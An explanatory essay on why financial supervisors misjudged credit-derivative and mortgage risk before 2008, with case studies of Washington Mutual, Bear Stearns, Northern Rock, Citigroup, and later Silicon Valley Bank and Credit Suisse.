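The study began in 2003 at the request of the Financial Stability Forum, a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. A working group met six times, heard presentations from 11 market participants and interviewed about 60 more. Some of its members also checked the reports that regulated firms file with their supervisors. The final version, the Joint Forum's *Credit Risk Transfer* (March 2005), concluded that the amount of risk moved by credit derivatives was "still quite modest" compared with all the credit risk in the financial system, and found no evidence of "hidden concentrations".

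The derivatives industry's trade association took this as reassurance, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA Heralds Joint Forum Study*. The Joint Forum's chairman, Gay Huey Evans, had already said the draft did not point to "immediate and significant concerns", according to Investment Executive's *Joint Forum issues report on credit risk transfer*.

The working group wrote that a precise answer would be impractical because it would require surveying a very large number of firms and analyzing many different products. Supervisors who reviewed insurers' filings found that credit derivatives and similar investments made up only about 1% of insurers' total investments. The group noted that this figure excluded affiliates that were not themselves insurers and faced no solvency regulation, and that several of these were among the largest participants in the market. AIG's swap unit was an affiliate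 of this kind, but the group named no firms and did not say how much risk the affiliates had taken on.

Interviews were a poor way to find a concentration of risk. Suppose ten banks have each bought $10 billion of protection from the same insurer. Each bank regards its protection as safe, because the insurer has a AAA rating and has promised collateral, but doesn't know that the total is $100 billion. The insurer knows the total but believes it will never have to pay. An interviewer could get honest answers from all 11 firms and still hear of no problem, while adding up the positions would reveal it.

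The group also asked mainly about risk that banks had passed to others. It recorded that issuers of CDOs often had trouble selling the super-senior slice and in many cases kept it, but it didn't ask how much of this risk the banks had accumulated. Two years later UBS held $50 billion of it. Most of the group's figures for American insurers dated from the end of 2002, before AIG started to insure mortgage CDOs in 2004.

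Supervisors tended to be reassured when an instrument had a high rating or would be among the last to take losses. John Carroll of Britain's FSA, who worked on the study, told Risk magazine that insurers had typically taken the higher-rated slices, according to *Regulators put credit risk transfer in the spotlight*. The largest sellers of protection in the group's figures were the American bond insurers, which guarantee other people's debt and had over $200 billion of exposure. The group compared the insurers' business to selling options on catastrophe, since they would lose heavily only if many sound borrowers failed together. It took some comfort from their expertise and from the scrutiny of regulators and rating agencies. The two biggest bond insurers lost their AAA ratings in June 2008.

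The report's 17 recommendations were better than its conclusion. The group told investors not to rely only on ratings, firms to test their assumptions about correlation, and buyers of protection to ask whether the seller might fail at the same time as the borrower. But these were only recommendations, and supervisors acted most forcefully on the one about unconfirmed trades. The Joint Forum returned to the subject in 2008 and found that a failure to understand some of the risks had contributed to the turmoil of 2007, according to IAS Plus' *Joint Forum paper on credit risk transfer* (2008).

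Regulators still lacked basic data in 2007. A Federal Reserve staff paper that year cited a survey by the rating agency Fitch in which respondents had sold $377 billion more protection than they had bought. According to the paper, firms outside the survey, such as hedge funds and pension funds, must have bought the difference.

### The IMF's version in 2006

In April 2006, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) presented its half-yearly report on financial stability and called the near-term outlook "as good as it gets" (*Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report*, 2006). The report's chapter on credit derivatives opened by stating that there was growing recognition that banks had made the financial system more resilient by spreading credit risk among many investors instead of keeping it (*Global Financial Stability Report, April 2006*, 2006). As evidence, it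 cited "fewer bank failures and more consistent credit provision", in a passage that the blog post *A couple of quotes* (2010) reproduces.

The chapter also argued that supervisors could use the prices of credit default swaps to see trouble coming, because the price of a swap on a company rises when traders think default is more likely. But these prices reflect what traders believe, and in 2006 traders were no more worried about mortgages than officials were.

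The IMF's executive directors, who represent its member countries, had discussed the report on March 27. The *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006) shows that they agreed that dispersing risk had benefits but noted that the new markets had not been through a severe downturn. They called the lack of information about where the risk had gone a major challenge, and they identified subprime lending as the main area of concern in the American mortgage market. But they thought that trouble in weaker parts of the financial markets was "unlikely to pose systemic risks", and they wanted regulators to rely more on markets to correct themselves. They missed that subprime losses would reach the big banks through the top slices of CDOs.

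Not everyone found the IMF convincing. In Salon's *Brother, can you spare some credit?* (2006), Andrew Leonard pointed out that banks were passing the job of judging borrowers to investors with less experience of it, and asked why a pension fund should know whether a loan to a Brazilian power company was sound. He also cited the economist Edward Chilcote on the 2005 downgrades of General Motors and Ford, which cost hedge funds hundreds of millions of dollars although neither company had defaulted. Standard & Poor's had cut both to junk status on the day of Greenspan's speech.

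### The economists at the BIS

Claudio Borio and William White worked at the Basel-based Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. In August 2003 they presented *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (2004) at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's yearly symposium for central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming.

Most central bankers at the time believed that keeping inflation low would keep the economy steady. The BIS economists thought that low inflation could hide a dangerous boom. When people trust a central bank to control inflation, rapid lending may push up the prices of houses and shares while consumer prices stay stable. A central bank that watches only consumer prices then sees no reason to raise interest rates, and lending continues until borrowers can't repay. White wanted central banks to raise rates in good times even without inflation, and banks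 to build up reserves to use in a downturn.

According to *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear* (Balzli and Schiessl, 2009), central bankers preferred Greenspan's view. Greenspan doubted that central banks could successfully target the prices of assets such as houses. The BIS economists were right that a credit boom could end badly even without inflation. But they warned about booms in general, so a supervisor could learn little from them about which firms or products were in danger.

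Their remedy of higher interest rates is more doubtful. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from 1% to 5.25% between June 2004 and June 2006, and some of the worst mortgage lending happened during and just after those two years. Turner argues in *Did Central Banks Cause the Last Financial Crisis?* (2017) that raising rates beyond what the economy needs is the wrong way to keep the financial system stable. After the crisis, the IMF and the BIS disagreed again, this time about the emergency measures central banks used to try to revive their economies. *New Monetary Policy Revolution* (2021) concludes that those who had predicted financial ruin were wrong.

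White's other remedy fared better. In 2010 the Basel Committee gave national supervisors the power to make banks hold additional capital of up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets during credit booms, and to lift the requirement afterward.

### Corrigan's report and Geithner's speeches

Gerald Corrigan, a Goldman Sachs executive and former president of the New York Fed, led a group of banks, hedge funds and other firms that reviewed the industry's risk management. Greenspan had called the group's formation "a very encouraging development". In its July 2005 report, the group argued that severe shocks had become less likely but could do more damage, because markets had become faster, more complicated and more closely linked. It urged firms to clear their backlog of unconfirmed trades, examine hedge funds more closely before trading with them, and make sure they understood complex products.

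Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, made a similar argument in speeches in 2006. He thought the changes that protected the system against small shocks might make large ones worse. He wanted banks to test themselves against more extreme events and to be more careful about the collateral they accepted.

Both men described the danger well but looked for it mainly in the dealings between large banks and hedge funds, as did many others. An analyst at Fitch told the magazine CFO that risk might be "reconcentrated in hedge funds", and 21% of the finance executives in the magazine's survey thought the new products created hidden concentrations. Two of Bear Stearns's hedge funds collapsed in 2007, but the losses that forced governments to act were at banks, insurers and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

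Regulators acted where dealers could agree on what to do. The New York Fed started its campaign against unconfirmed trades two months after Corrigan's report. American and British supervisors also reviewed how banks managed their dealings with hedge funds. Neither effort led to a limit on how much protection a firm could sell.

### Rajan at Jackson Hole

In August 2005 the Jackson Hole symposium celebrated Greenspan's years at the Federal Reserve, which were about to end. But Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, argued in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005) that new ways of paying people who manage money had changed the risks they took.

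Bankers in the 1950s earned a mostly fixed salary, so they gained little from taking risks. Modern investment managers earn more when they beat their competitors, and their pay falls much less when they do badly. This gives them a reason to take "tail" risks, which make a little money in most years and lose a lot in a rare bad one. For example, a manager might sell default protection that earns $2 million in a normal year and loses $150 million in one year out of 50. On average the strategy loses about $1 million a year. But it has an 82% chance of making money every year for ten years, in which case a manager who keeps a fifth of the gains would earn $4 million.

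Rajan thought that managers also copy one another, because a manager who loses money when everyone else does is unlikely to be fired. Low interest rates make both habits worse, because managers have to take more risk to reach their targets. He doubted that banks would restrain them, because banks could earn fees by creating whatever investors wanted, including risky interest-only mortgages. He warned that in a bad enough crisis, banks might not know where the losses were and might refuse to lend to one another, and "the inter-bank market could freeze up", as it did two years later.

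He was less accurate about where the losses would fall. He expected banks to suffer mainly on the first-loss slices they kept, but their largest losses came from super-senior slices. He concentrated on hedge funds, pension funds and insurers, and noted that insurers' exposure was mostly in senior slices, which lose money only in a serious downturn. He also thought the probability of a catastrophe was small and said there was too little data to estimate it.

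In his speech *The Greenspan Era* (2005), Raghuram Rajan suggested that top managers should have to invest perhaps 10% of their pay in the assets they managed and leave it there until a year after they quit. No regulator took up the idea at the time. After the crisis, many countries required banks to defer part of senior bankers' bonuses.

The formal reply came from Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Kohn (2005), in *Jackson Hole Conference*, set out what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", that new financial products generally make both firms and the system more robust. He made several points against Rajan:

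- Individual investors could be taking more risk without the system as a whole becoming more fragile.
- Japan, whose economy still relied on traditional banks, had suffered more from financial trouble than any other rich country in the previous 15 years.
- Fund managers mostly worked for firms that wanted to protect their reputations and would set pay accordingly.
- Firms would get around rules on pay. A 1993 law that discouraged some kinds of executive pay had pushed companies toward stock options, which then caused problems of their own.

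The point about Japan was good, since Rajan had no evidence that the older system was safer overall. The point about reputations depended on employers being able to see the risks their staff were taking, but senior managers at UBS and AIG did not understand the risks either, so they had no reason to change how they paid people.

Others at the meeting were split. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise largely misguided. The other official discussant, Hyun Song Shin, had co-written the 2001 critique of value at risk. *The Greenspan Era*, a summary of the symposium (Kahn 2005), reports that participants disagreed about whether markets had become riskier and that some were skeptical of regulating managers' incentives. On the first day, Greenspan had observed that history "has not dealt kindly" with the aftermath of long periods in which investors ask little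 reward for taking risk.

### The argument from a good record

Kohn's best evidence that the system could withstand shocks was that banks had kept lending between 2000 and 2002, when share prices fell by almost half and Enron and WorldCom went bankrupt. He considered these events extreme by most definitions. Greenspan and the IMF relied on the same evidence.

Banks did come through 2001, but the spreading of risk can't explain much of that. The Joint Forum cited a Standard & Poor's estimate that all the world's banks together had passed on only about $100 billion of credit risk through credit derivatives. Officials said both that little risk had built up outside the banks and that transferring risk had protected the banks in 2001, but transfers that small could hardly have protected them. Rajan offered another explanation, that central banks had stepped in. The Federal Reserve cut its main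 rate from 6.5% to 1% between January 2001 and June 2003.

A record also gives little evidence about other kinds of shock. The losses of 2001 and 2002 fell mainly on shares and company debt, while American house prices kept rising. Rajan asked whether past shocks had been "large enough and in the right places" to test the system, and pointed out that a fall in share prices might do less harm than trouble in credit markets. AIG had not yet sold any protection on mortgage CDOs, so that business had no record.

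Even a relevant record needs to be very long if disasters are rare. The table shows how often a system would get through ten years without a crisis, assuming that the chance is the same every year:

| Average time between crises | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% |
| 50 years | 82% |
| 25 years | 66% |
| 10 years | 35% |

Suppose an official starts out thinking it equally likely that crises come, on average, once in 25 years or once in 100. After ten years without a crisis, the official should put the chance that the rate is once in 100 years at only 58%.

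In the good years, rising house prices also hid how bad the home loans were. Suppose a family buys a $200,000 house with a $190,000 loan it cannot afford. If the price has risen 10% when the family runs out of money, it can sell for $220,000 and repay the bank in full. If the price has fallen 10%, the house sells for $180,000 and the bank loses $10,000, before any costs. So while prices rise, a lender that stops checking incomes will have hardly any more losses than a careful one, and its record will seem to justify lending more.

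### The delay over risky mortgages

Supervisors saw that mortgage lending was getting looser. By 2005 about 30% of new American mortgages let borrowers pay only the interest at first, or less than the interest, up from under 10% in 2003, according to the GAO. On a $300,000 loan over 30 years at 6.5%, the interest comes to $1,625 in the first month and the full payment is $1,896. If the starting payment is calculated at 1.5% instead, the borrower might pay only $1,035, and the unpaid $590 of interest is added to the debt. A family earning $4,000 a month would spend about a quarter of its income on the starting payment but almost half on the full one.

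In December 2005 the four federal bank supervisors and the regulator of credit unions proposed guidance that lenders making such loans should check whether a borrower could afford the full payment, including any interest added to the debt. Lenders objected that the agencies exaggerated the risk and that the business would go to competitors the agencies did not regulate. The agencies issued the final guidance at the end of September 2006.

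The guidance left out the most common kind of subprime loan, which had a fixed rate for two years and then a higher rate that moved with the market. Supervisors proposed a separate statement on those loans in March 2007 and finished it on June 29, three weeks after Bear Stearns barred withdrawals from one of its mortgage funds. The delay covered the worst period of lending, since loans made in 2006 and early 2007 later defaulted at much higher rates than earlier ones.

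Faster guidance would still have missed many lenders, because it applied to banks, savings institutions and credit unions, while many subprime lenders answered only to state regulators. A 1994 law against abusive home loans allowed the Federal Reserve to write binding rules for every mortgage lender, but the Fed did not do so on a broad scale until July 2008.

### Greenspan's testimony

Greenspan, who had left the Federal Reserve in January 2006, testified before the House oversight committee on October 23, 2008, five weeks after the rescue of AIG. He said he was in a state of "shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had not led them to protect their shareholders. He told the chairman, Henry Waxman, that he had found a flaw in his view of how the world works. He said this shocked him because for 40 years he had had "very considerable evidence" that his view "was working exceptionally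 well".

His written statement put much of the blame on risk models. Banks had generally fed them data from only the previous two decades, which he called "a period of euphoria". He argued that data from periods of stress would have led to much higher capital requirements. He also proposed requiring firms that securitize loans to keep a meaningful part of the securities. Congress adopted a version of this in 2010, with a minimum of 5% for most deals. But UBS had kept a far larger share of the risk it created and still had not been careful.

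## What examiners saw inside the firms

Officials who studied credit derivatives from outside the firms had to guess where the risk had gone, but examiners could read a firm's files and question its managers. In its 1997 letter, the Federal Reserve had relied on examiners to make up for capital rules that missed much of the risk. Examiners noticed important weaknesses at Washington Mutual, Bear Stearns and Citigroup years before the losses, but examiners hardly looked at the British bank Northern Rock.

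### From a private letter to a public order

Supervisors station resident examiners inside the largest American banks year-round. The examiners read a bank's records, test samples of its loans and meet its managers. A bank may not publish its examiners' letters or ratings, so its lenders and investors cannot react to them.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised Washington Mutual, scored a bank from 1 (best) to 5 in six areas: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market prices. It then gave an overall rating. A 2 meant "fundamentally sound" and a 4 meant that the bank had unsafe practices or conditions. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) describes how a problem could move up from an examiner's memo to a court:

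| Step | What happens | Public? | Enforceable in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings memorandum | Examiners write to the manager responsible, who replies with a plan and a date | No | No |
| Matter requiring board attention | The yearly examination report tells directors to deal with the problem | No | No |
| Informal action | The board passes a resolution or signs a memorandum of understanding | No | No |
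| Formal action | The agency issues a cease-and-desist order or a fine | Yes | Yes |

A bank's overall rating largely determined how far a problem could be escalated. The OTS normally took only informal action at banks rated 1 or 2. Its policy called for formal action at a bank rated 3 if the managers seemed unable or unwilling to fix the problems, and there was a strong presumption of formal action at a bank rated 4. A separate law automatically restricts a bank once its capital falls below set levels.

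### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual had over $300 billion of assets and was by far the largest firm the OTS supervised. The agency spent about 31,500 hours on the examination that began in January 2007, roughly a year's work for 17 people.

In 2005 the bank decided to move from fixed-rate mortgages to riskier loans. The next year it estimated that selling a subprime loan earned 1.5% of the loan's value, compared with 0.19% for a fixed-rate one. About half of its subprime loans and 73% of its loans with optional low payments went to borrowers who stated their income without proving it. By 2007 it had 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside brokers, or about one for every 2,400.

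Examiners saw most of the bank's problems. Between 2003 and 2008 they sent it 193 memoranda containing 545 findings, many of them about careless lending. In 2005 they warned that the strong housing market might be hiding the true credit risk. But the number of "criticisms", the most serious kind of finding, fell from 25 in 2003 to one in 2007, while the bank was moving into riskier loans. The bank made almost $618 billion of home loans from 2005 to 2007.

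The OTS rated the bank 2 every year until February 2008. Examiners told the inspectors general that lowering the asset quality rating would have been hard while the bank was making money and borrowers were paying. Under the agency's own handbook, profits and low recent losses were not enough to justify a good rating for a bank with high credit risk.

The OTS also relied largely on the bank's own computer system to track whether the bank had fixed each problem. Examiners were supposed to check the entries, but the inspectors general found signs of such checks on only three of eight status reports. In 2006 the bank stopped marking which findings were repeats. When examiners criticized a department, the bank often replaced its manager and then asked for time for the new one to settle in.

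The OTS took its first informal action over the bank's lending after the bank had started losing money. In March 2008 the board passed a resolution that the bank's own regulatory relations officer had drafted. Two OTS regional officials objected that it required no specific fixes, but their director accepted it. In June the OTS told the bank it would have to sign a memorandum of understanding. The bank got the agency to drop a demand for an outside review of the board's oversight, and the two sides signed on September 7. The bank failed 18 days later, after depositors withdrew a net $16.7 billion in the eight days following Lehman's collapse.

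The FDIC, which insured the deposits, had its own examiner at the bank and rated its concern on a scale from A to E. Its score for Washington Mutual fell from B in 2003 to C in mid-2007 and E in mid-2008. This did not affect the bank's insurance premium, which depended mainly on the OTS rating and the bank's capital. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC could send in more staff only after showing that the bank posed a high risk, which was what it wanted the staff to find out. In 2006, the OTS for about two months refused an FDIC request to send more staff. In 2007 it let FDIC examiners in but denied them access to the home loan files.

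In 2008 the FDIC pressed for a rating of 4 and $5 billion of new capital. It could have acted on its own, but only after giving the OTS 60 days to act and then winning a vote of its own board, which included the OTS director. In an emergency it could skip the 60-day wait, but it still needed the vote. It tried to persuade the OTS instead, and the OTS agreed to the lower rating seven days before the bank failed.

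Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the OTS's fee income, and the agency's chief, John Reich, called the bank his "biggest constituent", according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*. That gave the OTS a motive to be lenient, but it probably doesn't fully explain the bank's favorable rating. The FDIC had reason to be strict, since the bank's failure could have emptied its insurance fund, yet it also accepted the 2 rating until 2008, on the grounds that the risks had not yet turned into losses.

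In October 2007, before the losses began, the OTS issued one public order against the bank, for breaking anti-money-laundering rules. It is easier to prove that a bank has broken a specific rule than to prove that its profitable lending is imprudent.

### Bear Stearns and the SEC's voluntary program

Until 2004 no American agency supervised the big investment banks as whole groups. The SEC regulated their brokerage units, but much of their business was in other units. When the European Union threatened restrictions on foreign groups that had no group-wide supervisor at home, the SEC offered to take on that role. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns accepted. In return, their brokerage units could use their own models to calculate capital.

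Each firm had to keep capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, or warn the SEC if it might fall short. It also needed enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured loans. About 13 SEC employees monitored the firms in teams of three, and seven more inspected them.

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that SEC staff had known about most of Bear Stearns's weaknesses. Before the firm joined the SEC's supervision program in November 2005, they knew that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and had exceeded its internal limits. They also learned that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, were short of staff and sat so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt. Some of its mortgage models had not been reviewed on time. The SEC had admitted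 the firm before finishing its inspection, as it did with three of the other four firms in the program.

The staff discussed these problems with Bear Stearns but did not make it cut its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. The firm had about $33 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money, and the program set no limit on this ratio. An older rule had let brokerage firms choose between a cap on borrowing of 15 times capital and a test based on what their customers owed them. The big firms had long used the test, though critics have since blamed the program for scrapping the cap.

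The program's test for cash assumed that a firm could always borrow against good securities. Bear Stearns doubted this, and by late 2006 it was running its own 60-day test, which counted only on credit lines it already had, and trying to arrange longer-term secured loans. After two of its hedge funds collapsed in June 2007, the SEC checked the firm's cash every day. In early March 2008 the firm had $21 billion, against a requirement of $5 billion. Within a week, lenders had stopped lending to it even against government-backed securities worth more than the loans, and on March 16 it agreed to a sale to JPMorgan Chase.

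The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, blamed Bear Stearns's collapse on a loss of confidence in a firm that had plenty of capital. The SEC Office of Inspector General thought that too little capital might have been the underlying problem. Bear Stearns met the 10% capital minimum throughout, but it had come to depend on secured loans because lenders no longer trusted it enough to lend without security. The office did not claim that weak supervision had caused the collapse.

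### Northern Rock

Northern Rock got most of its money from financial markets rather than depositors. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) classed it as a firm whose failure would do serious harm, so it should have received close attention. But about 18 months before the run on the bank in September 2007, an FSA panel decided it needed only light supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

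The FSA's internal auditors later counted eight supervisory meetings with the bank between January 2005 and August 2007. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that none took place in 2005 and five took place on a single day. The bank had no risk mitigation program, the list of problems and deadlines that the FSA used to follow up its reviews.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) published a summary of the audit in March 2008. The auditors found that supervisors had not pressed Northern Rock's managers about how its business would cope as markets changed. The FSA had assigned too few people to the bank, and they did not use all the information they had and got little oversight from their own managers. The auditors thought Northern Rock was an extreme case among the large firms they reviewed, and they mainly blamed how staff had applied the FSA's system, not the system itself.

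The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, told Parliament that it had been "nearly impossible" to predict the consequences of the credit crunch. He admitted that the FSA's stress tests had left out a general crisis in the credit markets, according to *FSA under fire over Northern Rock*. The House of Commons Treasury Committee was harsher, concluding that there had been clear warning signals and that the FSA had failed to get Northern Rock's board to act, according to *FSA blasted over Northern Rock "failure"*.

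### Citigroup

The OCC and the Federal Reserve both had teams of resident examiners at Citigroup. The bank's CDO desk sold some super-senior slices to investors as short-term paper and promised to buy the paper back if they could not sell it on. By 2007 these promises, which the bank called liquidity puts, covered $25 billion. Under the 2004 rule on conduits, a bank that treated such promises as short-term liquidity lines on AAA assets would have needed about $40 million of capital for that amount.

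In January 2005 the OCC told Citibank that its CDO business had grown faster than its controls. That March the Federal Reserve took a much stronger measure, barring Citigroup from large acquisitions, but it was responding to a series of legal and compliance scandals. It lifted the ban a year later, after Citigroup improved its compliance program. An internal review in 2005 found that the New York Fed's team at Citigroup was too small to keep up with its work.

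When investors stopped buying the paper in 2007, Citigroup had to take all $25 billion onto its own books. In November it disclosed $43 billion of exposure to super-senior slices backed by subprime mortgages. Robert Rubin, the former Treasury secretary who chaired Citigroup's executive committee, said he had not heard of the liquidity puts until that summer. The two agencies lowered Citigroup's ratings in 2008, after it had reported the losses. By the end of that year the government had put $45 billion into the company and agreed to guarantee about $300 billion of its assets.

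### Why findings did not become orders

In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to study why its supervisors had not done more. Beim's team interviewed people inside and outside the New York Fed, and many said that staff could see a problem and still find it hard to get the institution to act.

Beim found that examiners deferred to the banks they supervised. One person reported seeing supervisors begin to adopt the bank's point of view within three weeks on the job. Some thought a confrontational examiner would get less information, and examiners depended on the bank for nearly everything they knew. The OTS similarly relied on Washington Mutual's own system to check on the bank.

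Inside the New York Fed, a finding had to pass through many meetings before it reached the bank, and managers wanted everyone to agree. If five people must approve a finding and each has an 80% chance of doing so, only about a third of findings get through unchanged. The rest come out later or weaker. Staff were also afraid to speak up. Some waited to learn what their boss thought before giving their own opinion, so a manager who asked for views might hear only their own repeated back.

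These habits have some merit. A public order can start a run on a bank, so it makes sense to check findings carefully. No team can read every file at a bank the size of Citigroup without the bank's help. Beim wanted the New York Fed to keep the checks but hire more people willing to disagree, and to reward them for it.

The study relied on interviews at one institution after a disaster, when people tend to remember their doubts. But records at other agencies show much the same thing. At the OTS, two officials objected in writing to Washington Mutual's resolution, and their director overruled them.

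### How supervisors defended themselves

Supervisors often pointed out that the firms met the capital requirements. Washington Mutual counted as well capitalized on the day it closed, so the law that restricts weakly capitalized banks never applied. But a capital ratio doesn't reflect losses until the bank records them. JPMorgan Chase bought Washington Mutual and marked down the acquired loans by about $31 billion. The inspectors general thought the losses would eventually have used up Washington Mutual's capital. Part of an examiner's job is to act before that happens, and the OTS had the authority to do so.

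The SEC's argument that its legal powers were limited was stronger. In the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and that the firms' freedom to leave had weakened the program. The SEC closed the program the same day, September 26, 2008, when it had almost no firms left to supervise.

However, leaving would have hurt the firms, since they needed a supervisor to satisfy the European Union. The SEC Office of Inspector General also noted that Basel II, which the program followed, expected supervisors to step in early and demand more than the minimum capital when a firm's risks called for it. It found no sign that the staff had pressed Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008. The staff behaved as if they had no mandate to do so while the firm's capital ratio stayed above 10%.

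The Financial Services Authority argued that better supervision might not have saved Northern Rock, and that a bank's board and managers are responsible for keeping it sound. The first point is hard to refute for any single bank. Even the inspectors general called it speculative to say that an earlier order would have saved Washington Mutual. But if regulators had ordered Washington Mutual in 2006 to verify borrowers' incomes, it would probably have made fewer bad loans, whether or not it survived.

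### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

After the crisis Congress abolished the OTS, and Britain replaced the FSA with two new agencies. Before it was replaced, the FSA had added staff for its largest firms and set a minimum number of staff for each. Supervisors also paid more attention to whether banks could survive a run, but in March 2023 two large banks failed within ten days of each other.

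Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021, to over $200 billion. It put much of the money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. If a ten-year bond pays 1.5% and market rates rise to 4%, its price falls by about 20%. The capital rules let the bank ignore such losses on bonds it had not sold. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on a bond sale. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and asked for about $100 billion more on March 10, when regulators closed the bank.

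The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr. Examiners had 31 open findings at the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. In late 2021 they issued six about its plans for a cash shortage, yet rated its liquidity satisfactory. They lowered the overall rating from 2 to 3 in August 2022, about seven months before the failure, almost the same interval as at Washington Mutual. They then began work on a memorandum of understanding but had not delivered it when the bank failed.

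Examiners had been slower to act on the bonds. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 they noticed weaknesses in how the bank measured its interest rate risk, but they did not tell the bank to expect a formal finding until November 2022.

Barr blamed the delays partly on the Federal Reserve's culture. Staff described pressure to gather more evidence before acting, and Barr traced some of that pressure to a 2018 law that loosened rules for mid-sized banks and to the lighter supervision that followed. The staff's accounts sound much like what Beim heard 14 years earlier at the New York Fed, although the San Francisco Fed supervised this bank. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, wanted an outside investigation instead of an internal review.

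Supervisors have since disagreed about the remedy. Barr wanted examiners to escalate faster and make banks with serious weaknesses hold more capital or cash. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed reserving their formal findings mainly for problems that could materially harm a bank's finances. The argument for this is that a long list of findings about procedures can distract examiners and bankers from one large risk, as the 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank may have done. But most of the findings at Washington Mutual were about how it made loans, and its examiners did not think its finances were in danger until 2008.

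Credit Suisse suggests that tougher supervision is not always enough. The Swiss regulator FINMA reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews there between 2018 and 2022 and listed 382 points that needed action, 113 of them involving high or critical risks. Since 2012 it had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank, a formal step that the OTS had avoided over Washington Mutual's lending. The bank still went from one scandal to the next. Customers withdrew over 100 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022, and on March 19, 2023, the government arranged the bank's sale to UBS, even though the bank still met its capital requirements.

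FINMA concluded that it had reached the limits of its powers. It asked for the right to fine banks, to hold named managers responsible for their areas and to publish more of its enforcement decisions. In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry put the main blame on Credit Suisse's managers and directors. But it also criticized FINMA for a 2017 concession that let the parent bank report more capital than it otherwise could have.

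## Why the judgments went wrong

FINMA blamed a shortage of legal power for its failure to turn Credit Suisse around. Lack of power is also one of four common explanations for what supervisors got wrong before 2008. The others are that they lacked information, held mistaken beliefs or had poor incentives. More than one can be true, but each predicts something different:

| Main cause | What one would expect to find |
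|---|---|
| Lack of information | Supervisors acted where they had the facts and missed what nobody reported to them |
| Mistaken beliefs | Well-informed people with their own money at risk made the same mistake |
| Poor incentives | Insiders protected themselves, and supervisors left alone problems they knew about |
| Lack of power | Supervisors tried to act and the law stopped them |

### The official inquiries

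The six Democratic appointees on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission backed its main report, and the four Republicans wrote two dissents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*.

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable. It wrote that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". It said the SEC could have made the investment banks hold more capital, the New York Fed could have restrained Citigroup, and the Federal Reserve could have set standards for mortgage lending. Where regulators did lack authority, they could have asked for it. The majority blamed their inaction on faith in self-correcting markets and on pressure from an industry that spent heavily on lobbying.

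But the majority also found that officials did not clearly understand the system they oversaw and thought risk had spread out when it had become concentrated. A month before Lehman Brothers failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out who was exposed to Lehman's derivatives. The report therefore explains the failure by belief, incentives and information together, without ranking them. These explanations are compatible if they apply to different things. Elsewhere the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that regulators "at least suspected" that the mortgages would perform badly. An official could suspect that and still not know that Citigroup and AIG would bear the losses.

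In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, three of the Republicans, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, complained that the majority had listed everything that went wrong instead of what caused the crisis. They named ten causes, beginning with a credit bubble fed by cheap capital from China and the oil exporters and ending with the economic slump that followed the panic of September 2008. In *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services*, Thomas (2011) said that each of the ten was necessary for the crisis and that together they were sufficient. The three rejected both "too little regulation" and "too much regulation" as explanations.

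The dissenters drew their evidence mainly from abroad. Britain, Spain, Ireland, France and Australia also had housing bubbles, and some of these countries made little use of American-style securitization. Large financial firms failed in Iceland, Germany, Spain and Britain, often under rules the dissenters considered stricter than the American ones. They asked how lobbying in Washington, or Greenspan's ideology, could have caused supervisors to fail across Europe.

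That is a good argument against any explanation that depends on American politics. It is weaker against the other explanations, because European supervisors used the same Basel risk weights, mostly exempted conduits as the Americans did, and oversaw banks that bought the same American securities. If supervisors everywhere shared the same rules and beliefs, we would expect them to fail in similar ways. The dissenters partly accepted this and ranked weak international standards for capital and liquidity higher among the causes than the majority had.

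The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, blamed government housing policy. He argued that it had led to 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages, and that the crisis would not have happened without them. If he was right, the supervisors' misjudgments of securitization and swaps were secondary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of the debate, pointed out that his argument depends on the 27 million figure, which came from his colleague Edward Pinto. Pinto's broad definition of subprime included many loans to borrowers with middling credit scores.

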